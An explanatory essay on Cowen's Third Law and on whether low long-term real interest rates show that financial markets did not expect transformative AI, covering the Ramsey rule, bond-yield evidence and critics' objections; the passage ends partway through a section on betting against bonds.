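# Cowen's Third Law and reading AI expectations from real interest rates

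## What does Cowen's Third Law say, and why would anyone believe it?

Cowen's Third Law is the maxim that "all propositions about real interest rates are wrong." It comes from Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University who co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution. The law entered the debate about artificial intelligence in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that low long-term real interest rates showed that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The law implies that their argument is wrong, and they added an appendix on why they thought the argument held anyway. Cowen recommended the essay at Marginal Revolution (2023) and was "pleased" that they had dealt with his law separately.

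The nominal interest rate is the rate stated on a loan or bond. The real interest rate is the nominal rate minus expected inflation, and it measures the lender's gain in purchasing power. In a March 2022 Bloomberg column, *No One Really Understands Real Interest Rates*, Cowen gives the example of a 6% long-term rate with 4% inflation, which makes a real rate of 2%. He adds that almost everything beyond that subtraction is murky.

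Real interest rates are hard to measure partly because it is unclear how much inflation to subtract from the nominal rate. Someone who buys a thirty-year bond cares about inflation over the next thirty years, which nobody can observe on the day of purchase. Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem because their payments rise with consumer prices. If prices go up 4% in a year, a principal of $100 becomes $104 and the interest grows in proportion. The buyer is therefore bargaining over purchasing power directly, so the bond's yield is a market measure of the real rate. The American version is called TIPS (Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities). These bonds are fairly new, and the data that Chow and colleagues use begin in 1985 for Britain and only in 1999 for the United States.

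### The wording of the law

Cowen coined the Third Law while teaching macroeconomics and later wrote it down in *Tyler Cowen's three laws*, in April 2015, because readers kept asking for an official version. His First Law is that there is something wrong with everything, meaning that few arguments are decisive and that nobody understands an argument until they have found its major flaws. His Second Law is that there is a literature on everything. Cowen concluded from all three that people should not be too confident in their own judgment.

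Taken literally, the Third Law cannot be true, because it is itself a proposition about real interest rates. If all such propositions are wrong, so is the law. It can be false without paradox, provided that at least one other claim about real rates is correct. One could also reply that the law is about claims, not interest rates, and so does not cover itself. Cowen enjoys the self-reference. In Clearer Thinking's *Tyler's three laws and twelve rules* (2021), a podcast interview with Spencer Greenberg, he remarked that giving a reason why economists predict real rates so badly would violate the law. Chow and colleagues call it "Gödelian", after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose most famous proof uses a statement that refers to itself.

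### Cowen's evidence

Cowen's favourite case is government borrowing. In theory, a government that runs a larger deficit competes with private borrowers for the same savings, which pushes up the real rate and crowds out private investment. This seemed to hold in the United States in the 1990s, when taxes rose, the deficit shrank, real rates fell and investment grew. Cowen says this left economists confident in the theory. The United States then ran very large deficits for two decades, but real rates kept falling, often below zero.

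The puzzle predates Cowen's account of it. A 1985 Fortune article, archived by CNN Money, argued that the Reagan-era deficits had not raised real rates, so cutting them would not lower rates. Econbrowser's *The National Savings Identity, Crowding-Out, and Apocalypse Predicted* (2014) found that the government's real borrowing costs were still low by historical standards, despite congressional warnings about crowding out. This record weakens confident forecasts that rates would rise, but it doesn't prove that deficits have no effect. Rates might have fallen further without them, and we can't observe what would have happened.

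Investment is a second problem for standard theory. Firms should invest less when borrowing becomes more expensive, just as people buy fewer apples when the price rises. Cowen says this effect is not obvious in the data, even after economists adjust for the reasons real rates might have moved.

Cowen also cited the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Economists argued for years over whether it could move real rates at all, and their research converged on an effect so small that one could still dispute its existence. Yet by March 2022 the real federal funds rate (the overnight rate that the Fed steers, minus core inflation) was below -4%, and Cowen thought nobody doubted that the Fed's monetary expansion was a major reason.

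He also had no good explanation for why anyone would hold an asset that loses 4% of its purchasing power a year. The Harvard economist Gregory Mankiw gives a partial one in *Observations on Negative Interest Rates* (2009). If r is the real rate, a unit of consumption next year costs 1/(1 + r) units this year. At -4% that is about 1.04, so a saver gives up 104 baskets of goods now for 100 later. Economic theory rules out such a price only if people can store goods at no cost, and they can't. This shows that negative rates are possible, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell as far as -4%, or why so few people expected it to stay there.

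In Conversations with Tyler (2021), Cowen told the financial economist John Cochrane that the major forecasters, "who are not at all stupid", had been very wrong about real rates for decades. Cochrane replied that growth had slowed and that a low-growth economy has lower real rates, which he called "the first principle of macroeconomics". Cowen found it odd that so many clever people should get a first principle wrong. The 2023 argument about AI relies on the same link between growth and rates. Yet Cochrane also said he could list five theories of the long decline in rates and believed none of them. He had made a similar point in Cochrane (2015), a comment on a government report about long-term interest rates, where he warned readers to beware of the current forecasts because the downward trend had surprised the best forecasters.

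Cowen allowed one exception to his law in the Bloomberg column. It seemed clear to him that US real rates had "largely been falling for the last century". Economists still disagree about the shape of that fall. In *Low real interest rates*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Kindberg-Hanlon accepts that real rates have dropped by around five percentage points since the 1980s but treats the 1980s as the anomaly. On this account, rates were returning to normal in the 1990s and early 2000s, and a depressed economy pushed them down further after 2008. Many other economists attribute the fall to slow-moving trends such as ageing populations and weaker growth.

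### Drum's question and Sumner's answer

The journalist Kevin Drum replied to Cowen's list within days, questioning the Third Law in his own version of it. He suggested that low real rates make investment more likely because they lower the hurdle rate, the minimum return a firm requires before going ahead with a project.

The economist Scott Sumner answered him at Econlib (2015) that one should never reason from a price change, only from its cause. An interest rate is a price, and it can fall for opposite reasons. If households decide to save more, the supply of loans grows, the rate falls, and firms borrow and invest more. If firms become pessimistic and want to borrow less, both the rate and investment fall. Sumner thinks the second case is the usual one, because recessions, when investment is low, are the most common cause of low real rates.

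The years around the 2008 financial crisis fit that description. Andolfatto plotted the yields on inflation-linked Treasury bonds, which were around 2% before the recession. By 2011 the ten-year yield was close to zero and the five-year yield was well below zero. By Drum's reasoning, such cheap finance should have led to an investment boom, but Andolfatto read the decline as "a troubling sign".

Sumner's rule explains much of Cowen's puzzle about investment, though perhaps not all of it, since Cowen insists that the problem remains after adjusting for causes. The rule also applies to inferring expectations from bond yields. Many different conditions can produce a low real rate, so anyone drawing an inference from one has to show which conditions produced it.

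### Three causes of error

Chow and colleagues accept that economists understand real rates poorly. They cite the economist Jo Michell's list of seventy theories of what determines interest rates. But they think the confusion has three causes, and that choosing data carefully avoids all of them.

The simplest reason to believe the law is that people confuse nominal and real rates, which respond to different things. Economists have known the distinction since the early nineteenth century, but David Glasner still complains about this confusion in *Who Sets the Real Rate of Interest?* (Uneasy Money, 2013).

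Poor measurement probably does more harm. For periods before inflation-linked bonds existed, researchers have to estimate how much inflation people expected and subtract it from the nominal rate. Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015) describes a study by James Hamilton and three co-authors that did this for twenty countries, in some cases going back to 1800. They forecast inflation from its own recent past, using autoregressions re-estimated over a moving window of years. The method is reasonable, but people living through a war or a change of currency knew things about future inflation that past prices did not reflect. Old government bonds also carried a serious risk of default, so part of their yield compensated lenders for that risk. Chow and colleagues find two results in Paul Schmelzing's long history of interest rates implausible. One is a spike in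 the supposedly risk-free rate during the Napoleonic wars, which they think reflects fear of default, and the other is a negative expected real rate during the Second World War.

People can also misjudge how high real rates are at the time. The 1985 article at CNN Money, which considered the consumer price index unreliable over short periods, described real rates as low and stable. In retrospect, Kindberg-Hanlon calls real rates in the 1980s unusually high.

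In *Cowen's Third Law, illustrated* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen quoted a paper by Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Schmelzing which concludes that demographic and productivity factors are not "convincing drivers" of real rates over long spans. This is a problem for the 2023 argument, in which beneficial AI would raise rates through faster productivity growth. The finding is much weaker if the historical estimates are as bad as Chow and colleagues believe, but they are then left with two to four decades of good data from a handful of countries.

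The last cause they give is the time horizon. Prices and wages adjust slowly, so when a central bank changes the nominal rate, expected inflation doesn't immediately change to match, and the real rate changes too. Once prices catch up, only real factors such as economic growth should affect the real rate. Mankiw (2022) gives this as the textbook view: monetary policy dominates interest rates in the short run and is neutral in the long run. Much of Cowen's most striking evidence concerns short rates. In the December 2021 interview, he put the real rate at perhaps -5% by comparing nominal yields with the latest inflation figure of 6.2%. At the start of 2022, the US thirty-year inflation-linked yield was -0.4%. Both figures can be right if investors expected the high inflation to be temporary.

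The remedy is to look only at long-term inflation-linked bonds. Their yields are already real, so they can't be mistaken for nominal yields, and there is no need to estimate what inflation people expected in the past. The governments in the sample are unlikely to default, and the central bank's influence should average out over twenty or thirty years.

That answers the complaint about measurement well, but not completely. Chow and colleagues concede that these yields also contain risk premia (extra return for bearing risk) and distortions from thin trading. Andolfatto's chart has a sharp upward spike around the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008, when investors were unlikely to be expecting faster growth.

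The case for separating long rates from short ones is weaker. During 2022 the US thirty-year real yield rose from -0.4% to 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attribute this mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy, which they think raised short-term real rates and the risk premium on long-term ones. A thirty-year rate is roughly an average of thirty one-year rates, so even if short rates were four points higher for three years, that would add only 0.4 points. Most of the two-point rise must have had another source, and if that was the risk premium, then the long yield moved a lot for reasons other than long-run growth. In March 2022 Mankiw had written that inflation-linked bonds pointed to a few more decades of low real rates. The rise did not refute him, since 1.6% was about the level before the pandemic, but anyone who had treated that spring's yield as a final forecast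 for the next thirty years would have had to revise it by the end of the year.

The three causes also don't account for everything on Cowen's list. The chart in the 2014 Econbrowser post includes the ten-year TIPS yield, and real borrowing costs were low by that measure too. Bad data can explain why economists disagree about the nineteenth century, but not why they failed to foresee the path of a yield they could check daily.

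How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads the law. On a strong reading, nobody can know anything about real rates, so inferring expectations about AI from them is worthless. That reading is hard to reconcile with Cowen's own exception and with the moral he drew in 2015, which concerned overconfidence rather than the impossibility of knowledge. On a weak reading, anyone who makes a claim about real rates should expect large errors, and the failed forecasts support this well. The argument about AI could then still hold, but only if AI's effect on real rates would be large enough to stand out from swings like the two points of 2022.

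## How do low real rates suggest that markets do not expect transformative AI?

Chow and colleagues argue that AI's effect on real rates would be very large, so that its absence tells us something. Their argument has four premises:

1. Real interest rates rise when people expect much faster economic growth.
2. Real interest rates also rise when people expect a higher risk of human extinction.
3. Long-term real rates were low. The US thirty-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%.
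4. Financial markets make good use of public information.

In this debate, aligned AI brings very fast growth and unaligned AI causes human extinction. If investors had thought either outcome was likely within thirty years, the thirty-year real rate would have been high. It was low, so they thought neither was likely. If premise 4 is true, investors had probably judged the evidence well, and transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for decades. Otherwise, they were missing something enormous and long-term bonds were badly overpriced. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first conclusion, though they call their argument only one of several models a forecaster should consider.

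The US thirty-year real rate averaged only 0.7% over 2022, and long-term rates were low in other countries too. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of -2.4%, which shrinks £100 of purchasing power to about £30 by the end. Austria had a hundred-year bond that yielded less than 3% with no protection against inflation.

Premise 4 is a loose form of the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), the claim that prices already reflect public information, so no one can expect to beat the market systematically. Prices can still be wrong under the EMH. Chow and colleagues think any given price almost certainly is, but that nobody knows in which direction. They cite two cases in which prices were informative. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, the stock market seems to have identified the responsible firm before any definitive information was public. And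 when the first hydrogen bomb tests became public in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% while those of firms producing other candidate metals stayed flat, from which the economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bomb contained lithium. In both cases, some people already knew the relevant fact. Forecasting a technology thirty years ahead is harder, and Chow and colleagues list tests of long-range market forecasts as future research.

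Eugene Fama pointed out in 1970 that nobody can test the EMH by itself, because judging a price requires a theory of what the price should be. For real interest rates, Chow and colleagues take that theory from the Ramsey rule.

### The Ramsey rule

The rule is r = ρ + σg, where r is the real interest rate.

The term ρ (rho) combines impatience with the risk of death. If everyone expected humanity to die out next year, nobody would have a reason to save. Borrowers would compete for very little money, and the real rate would rise.

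The term g is the expected growth of consumption. People who expect to be much richer next year would rather spend now, while they are still comparatively poor. This wish to spread spending over time, called consumption smoothing, leads them to save less and borrow more, which again pushes up the rate.

σ (sigma) measures how strong that wish is. It depends on how quickly marginal utility, the extra well-being from spending one more dollar, falls as people grow richer. If σ were zero, an extra dollar would be worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, and growth would not affect the rate. If σ is 1, which economists call log utility, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar.

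Chow and colleagues set σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which the researcher Tom Davidson uses as the threshold for "explosive growth", gives 31%. Real rates in their data never exceeded 5%. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact value of σ. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that grew out of the essay, gives a usual range that corresponds to σ between 0.5 and 5. Even at 0.5, growth of 30% implies a real rate of 16%.

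### A one-year illustration

The rule in this form assumes that people know what growth will be. When they don't, what matters is the average value of a future dollar across all the possible outcomes. With log utility, a dollar next year is worth 1/(1 + g) as much as a dollar today, and it is worth nothing if everyone is dead. The real rate then comes from

1 + r = 1.01 ÷ (average value of next year's dollar).

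Take a one-year loan and normal growth of 1.8%. The probabilities here are only an illustration.

- With no chance of AI, next year's dollar is worth 1/1.018, or 0.982. The real rate is 2.8%.
- With a 10% chance of 30% growth, the average value is 0.9/1.018 + 0.1/1.30, or 0.961. The real rate is 5.1%.
- With a 10% chance of extinction, the average value is 0.9/1.018, or 0.884. The real rate is 14.2%.

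In the case where growth might reach 30%, average growth is 4.6%. Putting that average into the Ramsey rule would give a rate of 5.6%, but the true rate is 5.1% because people value money least in the outcome where growth is fastest. Extinction affects the rate much more than growth does because a dead saver gets no use out of the repayment, while one who is 30% richer still gets some.

### Why the two cases converge over thirty years

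Over thirty years, a bond's value to its owner depends little on whether AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone. Suppose aligned AI arrives in ten years and the economy then grows at 30% a year for twenty. People end up about 190 times richer than they were when AI arrived (1.3^20 ≈ 190), so an extra dollar is worth about half a percent of what it was worth to them before. That is almost nothing to someone deciding whether to buy a thirty-year bond, so in either case the bond is of much use only if transformative AI doesn't arrive.

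Chow and colleagues quantify this in a spreadsheet model. They took the yearly chances of transformative AI from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecast its arrival from trends in computing power: 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. The model assumes that the economy grows at 1.8% until AI arrives, and that humanity then has a 15% chance of dying out, the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. If humanity survives, growth jumps to 30%. ρ and σ keep their earlier values.

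The thirty-year real rate comes out at 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI. Raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. That gap comes from AI that arrives late in the period, before people have had time to grow very rich.

Timelines matter far more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the thirty-year real rate (percentage points) |
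|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

Bond buyers demand extra yield roughly equal to the yearly chance that AI arrives, because a bond is worth almost nothing to its owner once it has. A 50% chance of arrival within five years is about 13% a year, which raises the rate by 13 percentage points. A 50% chance within ten years is a little under 7% a year, which raises the rate by 6.5 points.

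Real rates have not risen by anything like 6.5 or 13 points, so the case against ten-year timelines is strong if the model is roughly right. The case against longer timelines is much weaker, because a 20% chance by 2043 adds only 1.1 points, about half of the swing in 2022. The model also estimates only how much AI would add to the rate, while a bond yield includes everything else that affects it. Even without AI, the model's rate is 2.8%, well above the 1.6% that investors received. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to the model's simplicity, since it omits factors such as precautionary saving (saving as insurance against bad times), and they say that the difference AI makes is what counts. That is reasonable for a difference of 6.5 points. But nobody knows what the real rate would have been at the end of 2022 if investors had never thought about AI, so a difference of half a point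 or a point could not be detected.

### Why bonds and not stocks

Chow and colleagues think it is futile to infer these expectations from the share prices of AI companies and chipmakers instead of real rates. A high share price can reflect hopes for aligned AI but not fears of unaligned AI, because shares are worthless if everyone dies. Even if AI goes well, its developers may not keep the profits. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a company that built something so powerful. Stock indices would also exclude a developer that is private or does not exist yet.

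Faster growth could even make shares cheaper. A share is worth its future dividends, discounted at a rate that includes the real interest rate. Faster growth increases dividends, but by the Ramsey rule it also raises the discount rate, by σ times the increase in growth. Share prices therefore fall on average if σ is above 1 and rise if it is below 1. (This condition is reversed in both the essay and the 2023 paper, although the paper's example is correct.) Economists disagree about which case is realistic. One estimate cited in the paper corresponds to σ = 10, at which good news about growth would sharply lower share prices, while the paper's own regressions suggest a σ of about 0.5.

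Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, also use bonds rather than shares, for a similar reason. The price of a safe bond depends only on how much people value money at a future date, while the price of a share also depends on how much the company will pay out, so a change in the share price could come from either.

### Do real rates follow growth?

The link between growth and real rates is standard theory, but it should also be visible in data. The 2023 essay tests it with scatter plots that pair the yield on an inflation-linked bond with the country's average growth over the life of the bond, for horizons of ten, fifteen and twenty years. The United States and Britain appear at all three horizons, and Australia and Canada at ten years only. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. Chow and colleagues fitted a line through the ten-year points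 and found that the US yield at the end of 2022 implied growth of 2.6% a year over the following decade, and the British yield 0.7%. They warn that this takes the fit "far too seriously", but neither figure looks like a sharp acceleration in growth.

Chow and colleagues ran no formal tests and acknowledge several weaknesses. Growth and real rates both change slowly, the periods overlap, the four economies tend to move together, and a correlation can't show which variable causes the other. The overlap is severe because, with data up to 2022, a twenty-year comparison for the United States can start only between 1999 and 2002. Neither country has yet had two complete twenty-year periods that don't overlap. A second set of plots compares nominal rates on ordinary bonds with nominal growth in 39 countries since 1954. The relationship is again positive, but inflation raises both quantities, so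 they treat it as much weaker evidence.

The 2023 paper improves on this by measuring expectations directly, using surveys in which professional forecasters predicted growth and inflation ten years ahead for 89 countries. Chow and colleagues subtracted an estimate of default risk from each country's ten-year real rate and compared the result with forecast growth. For inflation-linked bonds, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. For ordinary bonds, with forecast inflation subtracted, the real rate was only about 0.2 points higher. Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes over time, because errors in measuring a country's default risk partly cancel out. When forecasters raised their growth expectations, real rates rose by about half a point on average for each extra point of expected growth.

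This is better evidence than the scatter plots, and the relationship runs in the predicted direction in every regression. But changes in expected growth accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in real rates. A further test, meant to establish causation using news about patents, was unfinished in that version. In the June 2026 version, according to Andrews and Farboodi, real rates again rise with both expected and actual growth across countries.

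Other work also suggests that expected growth has a modest effect on real rates. Rachel and Smith's *Are Low Rates Here to Stay* accounts for about 4 points of a 4.5-point fall in global real rates. Slower expected growth contributed, but changes in people's willingness to save and invest mattered more. The San Francisco Fed's *Does Slower Growth Imply Lower Interest Rates?* describes private forecasters who lowered their long-run growth forecasts without changing their forecasts of the real short-term rate.

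Chow and colleagues reply that AI would matter more than anything in these samples, because 30% growth would outweigh ageing populations and every other influence on real rates. If rates still rose by half a point for each point of growth at that scale, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise them by about 14 points. But the surveys cover ordinary changes in growth expectations, and Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which forecasts moved by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so applying the result to a change of 28 points means relying on the theory.

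### Seven centuries of contrary evidence

The main evidence on the other side is the study by Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing that Cowen quoted at Marginal Revolution to illustrate his Third Law. They published it in 2024, after describing an earlier version at VoxEU. It covers long-term real rates in eight countries over 700 years. Rates fell by an average of 0.016 percentage points a year from the fourteenth century onwards, or about 11 points in total. Departures from this trend faded quickly, with half of a typical shock gone within one to six years. Economic growth sped up over these centuries while real rates declined. Rogoff and his co-authors also found that population growth and real rates have risen and fallen together in recent decades, but they consider this an aberration from the longer record.

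That is a problem for an argument whose best data come from recent decades. Several other studies have also found a weak or negative link between growth and real rates. Andrews and Farboodi note that these studies used short-term rates, different estimates of expected inflation, or both. The point about short-term rates doesn't apply to Rogoff and his co-authors, who used long-term rates throughout.

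Chow and colleagues object instead to how the study measures inflation and default risk. Rogoff and his co-authors estimated expected inflation mainly from a weighted average of the previous seven years' inflation, and checked the result with other methods. Past inflation can be a poor guide to expected inflation. In September 2023, US inflation was 3.7% and falling. A simple forecast from past inflation would have projected 3.7% for the year ahead, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Errors like this obscure the relationship between growth and real rates, but they go in both directions and should mostly cancel out over centuries, so it is hard to see how they could produce a 700-year decline.

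Default risk is a better answer. As governments became more reliable, lenders demanded less extra yield to cover the risk of default, so the measured rate could fall for centuries even if the rate on a truly safe loan did not. Rogoff and his co-authors name declining default risk as a possible cause of the trend. The 2023 paper adds that people may have become more patient, which would lower ρ and let real rates fall while growth rose.

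This makes the negative correlation much weaker evidence, but it doesn't produce a positive one. The best historical test would be the industrial revolution, when growth increased roughly tenfold, but it started from so low a base that the increase was only one or two percentage points a year. With σ = 1, that would have raised real rates by the same amount over several generations, and changes in default risk could easily have hidden the rise. The long record therefore gives good reason to doubt that growth explains ordinary movements in real rates, but we can infer little from it about what growth of 30% would do.

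### Do people save less when they expect to die?

The evidence for the extinction premise is more indirect, since nobody can measure how the risk of extinction has changed over time. Chow and colleagues searched for research on extinction risk and real rates and found almost none. Studies of wars and other disasters are a poor substitute because survivors need their savings, so fear of a disaster can make people save more and push real rates down.

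They rely instead on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment became available in Malawi, people who could expect to live longer saved more and spent more on education. The treatment reached different places at different times, which let researchers separate its effect from other changes. In another Malawian study, people who had been too pessimistic about their life expectancy invested more in crops and livestock after researchers told them their actual chances of survival. In a study of Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that reduces life expectancy to around sixty, people who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The 2023 paper adds an American survey in which people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after the researchers controlled for income and attitudes to risk.

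These studies support the mechanism well, and the two from Malawi come close to showing cause and effect. However, they measure education and farming more often than financial saving, and one person's decision to save less doesn't move a national interest rate. Expecting extinction could reduce saving more than expecting only one's own early death, because people who expect to die young may still save for their children, but they have no reason to if their children will die at the same time.

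Cold War surveys about nuclear war are more relevant, but they are hard to use. The essay reports that people who thought war more likely saved less, while the 2023 paper says the same survey found that they saved more. Chow and colleagues had already judged that this research had severe limitations.

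## Could investors expect transformative AI while real rates stayed low?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish infer what investors believe from what long-term bonds pay. Critics have given two reasons this inference could fail. Expecting AI might not make people want to save less, and some investors might expect AI but lack the money or incentive to move bond prices.

### New goods

The Ramsey rule assumes that an extra dollar matters less to people as they grow richer. The economics writer Nicholas Decker questions this in an extract quoted in the Marginal Revolution post *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025). Growth gives people more of what they already buy, but also better goods and entirely new ones. If AI makes money more useful, people should save more for later, and real rates would fall.

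Suppose people expect their incomes to double in ten years. If they have log utility and can buy only the goods that exist today, a dollar will then be worth half as much to them as it is now, and the ten-year real rate is 8.2%. Now suppose AI also brings a treatment for ageing, and every further dollar spent on it buys more healthy life. If that makes a future dollar worth one and a half times as much as a dollar today, the real rate is -3.0%, even though incomes grow just as fast.

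Decker's own example, the television, which has become both cheaper and better, is a weaker case. If screens become twice as good, each dollar buys twice as much television, but with log utility, someone who already has twice as much values each additional unit half as much. The effects cancel, so people have no reason to save more. To push rates down, AI would have to create things that people want more than anything they can buy now.

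The economist Philip Trammell, who had raised the same point about the 2023 essay, replied in the comments on Decker's post. He wrote that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility as people grow richer but have not reversed it. His best guess was that most investors who foresaw an AI boom would expect an extra dollar to matter less to them. In that case, low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect a boom soon, though nobody can read beliefs from rates alone. Decker's gut feeling was that longer lives would make an extra dollar matter more overall. Trammell agreed that they could, depending on what the extra years cost. If life-extending treatment were cheap, everyone would buy it and still have money left over, so another dollar would add little.

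In their academic paper, Chow and colleagues concede that new goods could keep marginal utility high however rich people become, in which case beneficial AI would leave real rates unchanged. The same would happen if people cared only about how their spending compares with their neighbours', because a boom that raised everyone's spending equally would leave relative positions the same. Neither objection applies to AI that causes extinction, since both assume that people are still alive to consume.

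New goods can also transform an economy without raising measured growth. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of quartets grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and measured growth falls towards 1%, although everyone is better off than they would be without quartets. By the Ramsey rule, the real rate would fall too. AI could similarly change life enormously without producing 30% growth or raising bond yields.

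### Disasters that people survive

In the earlier illustration, a 10% chance of extinction next year raised the one-year real rate from 2.8% to 14.2%. If the 10% chance were of a disaster that halved everyone's spending, the rate would instead fall to -6.8%. A dollar would be worth twice as much to survivors of the disaster as it is today, so people would save more as a precaution.

Fear of AI could therefore move rates in either direction. If investors saw a 5% chance of extinction and a 5% chance of the disaster, the one-year rate would be 2.6%, almost the same as if they expected no trouble at all. (This assumes that the government still pays its debts after the disaster. If investors doubted that, they would demand a higher yield.)

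Uncertainty about growth has a similar effect. If possible growth rates follow a bell curve, the Ramsey rule gains a term:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

V is the variance of growth. If growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the new term lowers the real rate by half a point when σ = 1 and by 12.5 points when σ = 5. At the higher σ, investors who thought AI might bring either a boom or a slump could accept a low yield even if they expected fast growth on average.

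Chow and colleagues tested their spreadsheet model against a mild version of this problem. When they added a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053, Cotra's timelines still raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 points, compared with about 3 before. But stagnation is much less severe than losing half of everything, so we can't infer much from this test about investors who fear a collapse.

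### Gains for a few

If only a small elite expects to become rich, everyone else may keep saving as before. Chow and colleagues accept that inequality would dampen the rise in rates but give two reasons not to overstate this effect. Asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth, so the elite's wish to spend early would dominate. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

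The point about wealth is sound if the future winners know who they are and can spend their gains in advance. Someone with a large stake in an AI company can sell bonds today and spend the money. A programmer who might end up either rich or unemployed can't borrow against the good outcome, and has reason to save for the bad one. The academic paper allows for this. In models where people can't insure themselves against losing their income, the real rate depends on whoever most wants to save, and that person's worry about losing income lowers it. Faster growth still raises the rate, but if AI also made incomes riskier, the rate could rise much less or even fall.

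The claim about broad benefits is less convincing, because output could rise sharply while wages disappeared. People would know in advance that they would then depend on what they owned.

### A race to own AI labour

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models what households would do if they expected transformative AI. In the model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and productivity growth jumps to 30% a year. The total amount of labour stays the same, and each household controls a share of it that depends on how much capital the household owned when AI arrived. In the baseline case, a household that is 10% richer controls 10% more AI labour.

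Before AI arrives, capital therefore offers both its ordinary return and a claim to a share of the wages that humans used to earn. In the model, bonds don't provide this claim, so households would like to borrow to buy capital, and the interest rate has to rise until doing so is no longer profitable. Households also save heavily to get a larger share than others. Since they all start equal and save the same amount, none of them succeeds, and the extra capital only lowers the ordinary return on capital.

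Maresca ran the model with two sets of timelines, one from Cotra and one from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which puts more weight on the next few years. The first-year results are:

| Timelines | One-year rate, no competition | One-year rate, competition | Thirty-year rate, no competition | Thirty-year rate, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

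Competition makes even short-term rates jump, whereas without it the one-year rate hardly moves because AI is unlikely to arrive within the year. If this model is right, the low rates of 2022 were stronger evidence that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon than Chow and colleagues thought.

The size of the effect is doubtful because households in the model start by saving about 80% of economic output, which Maresca calls extreme. Even the direction depends on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share. If Treasury bonds counted as wealth too, people would hoard them for the same reason they hoard capital, and bond yields would fall along with the return on capital.

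A later paper by Maresca reaches the opposite result. Its model includes different kinds of households, and AI automates most of their work. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds grows from 6% to over 20%. The effect on bond yields is small and negative at every maturity. Blockworks, a financial news company, quotes Maresca's view that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

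That range is so wide that we can't infer investors' beliefs about AI from a bond yield without also knowing who they think will own the AI. The later model's boom is much smaller than 30%, so it doesn't refute the calculation for explosive growth. But it does mean that an investor could expect the economy to grow five times as fast as usual and still accept a yield near zero.

### Do traders think about AI at all?

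Even if expecting AI makes people want to save less, bond prices can reflect that expectation only if the people who set them have considered it. One reader of the 2023 essay predicted that a search of trading firms' internal messages would find no discussion of AI timelines and interest rates. Another wrote that nobody at Jane Street, a large trading firm, uses the firm's money for bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off.

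Chow and colleagues reply that anyone who has overlooked something as important as transformative AI is missing a chance to profit, and that some large investors have clearly considered it. The fund manager Cathie Wood expected artificial general intelligence within six to twelve years. Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the basis that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

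These examples show that the idea had reached Wall Street, but Wood and Son mainly invest in companies. The researcher Carl Shulman, who has himself invested on the assumption of short timelines, argued that people who expect transformative AI can get much better returns from AI and semiconductor shares than from betting on interest rates. If so, their expectations would affect share prices long before bond prices.

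Readers also argued about whether markets reacted late to Covid-19. US shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, two weeks after one reader's household had discussed what to stock up on in case they couldn't leave the house. Another reader pointed out that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for proof that the virus was spreading. Even if the first reader is right, the market was only weeks late. That delay would hardly matter to a thirty-year forecast, but it would matter a great deal if AI arrived suddenly.

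Believers may also have too little money to move real rates. Shulman thought they controlled less than $1 trillion and that a larger pool of investors would willingly trade against them. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US Treasury bonds at the time. Chow and colleagues answer that prices can move without much trading. In theory, sensible investors won't sell to a well-informed buyer at the old price, because they suspect the buyer knows something. That is true when they respect the buyer's judgment, but an investor who considers transformative AI absurd will see the trade as a mistake and take the other side.

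### The bet against bonds

Chow and colleagues challenged anyone who thought the market was wrong to bet on higher real rates. The simplest way is to short long-term government bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. Bond prices fall when yields rise because existing bonds pay less than new ones. The essay notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about shorting thirty-year government bonds.

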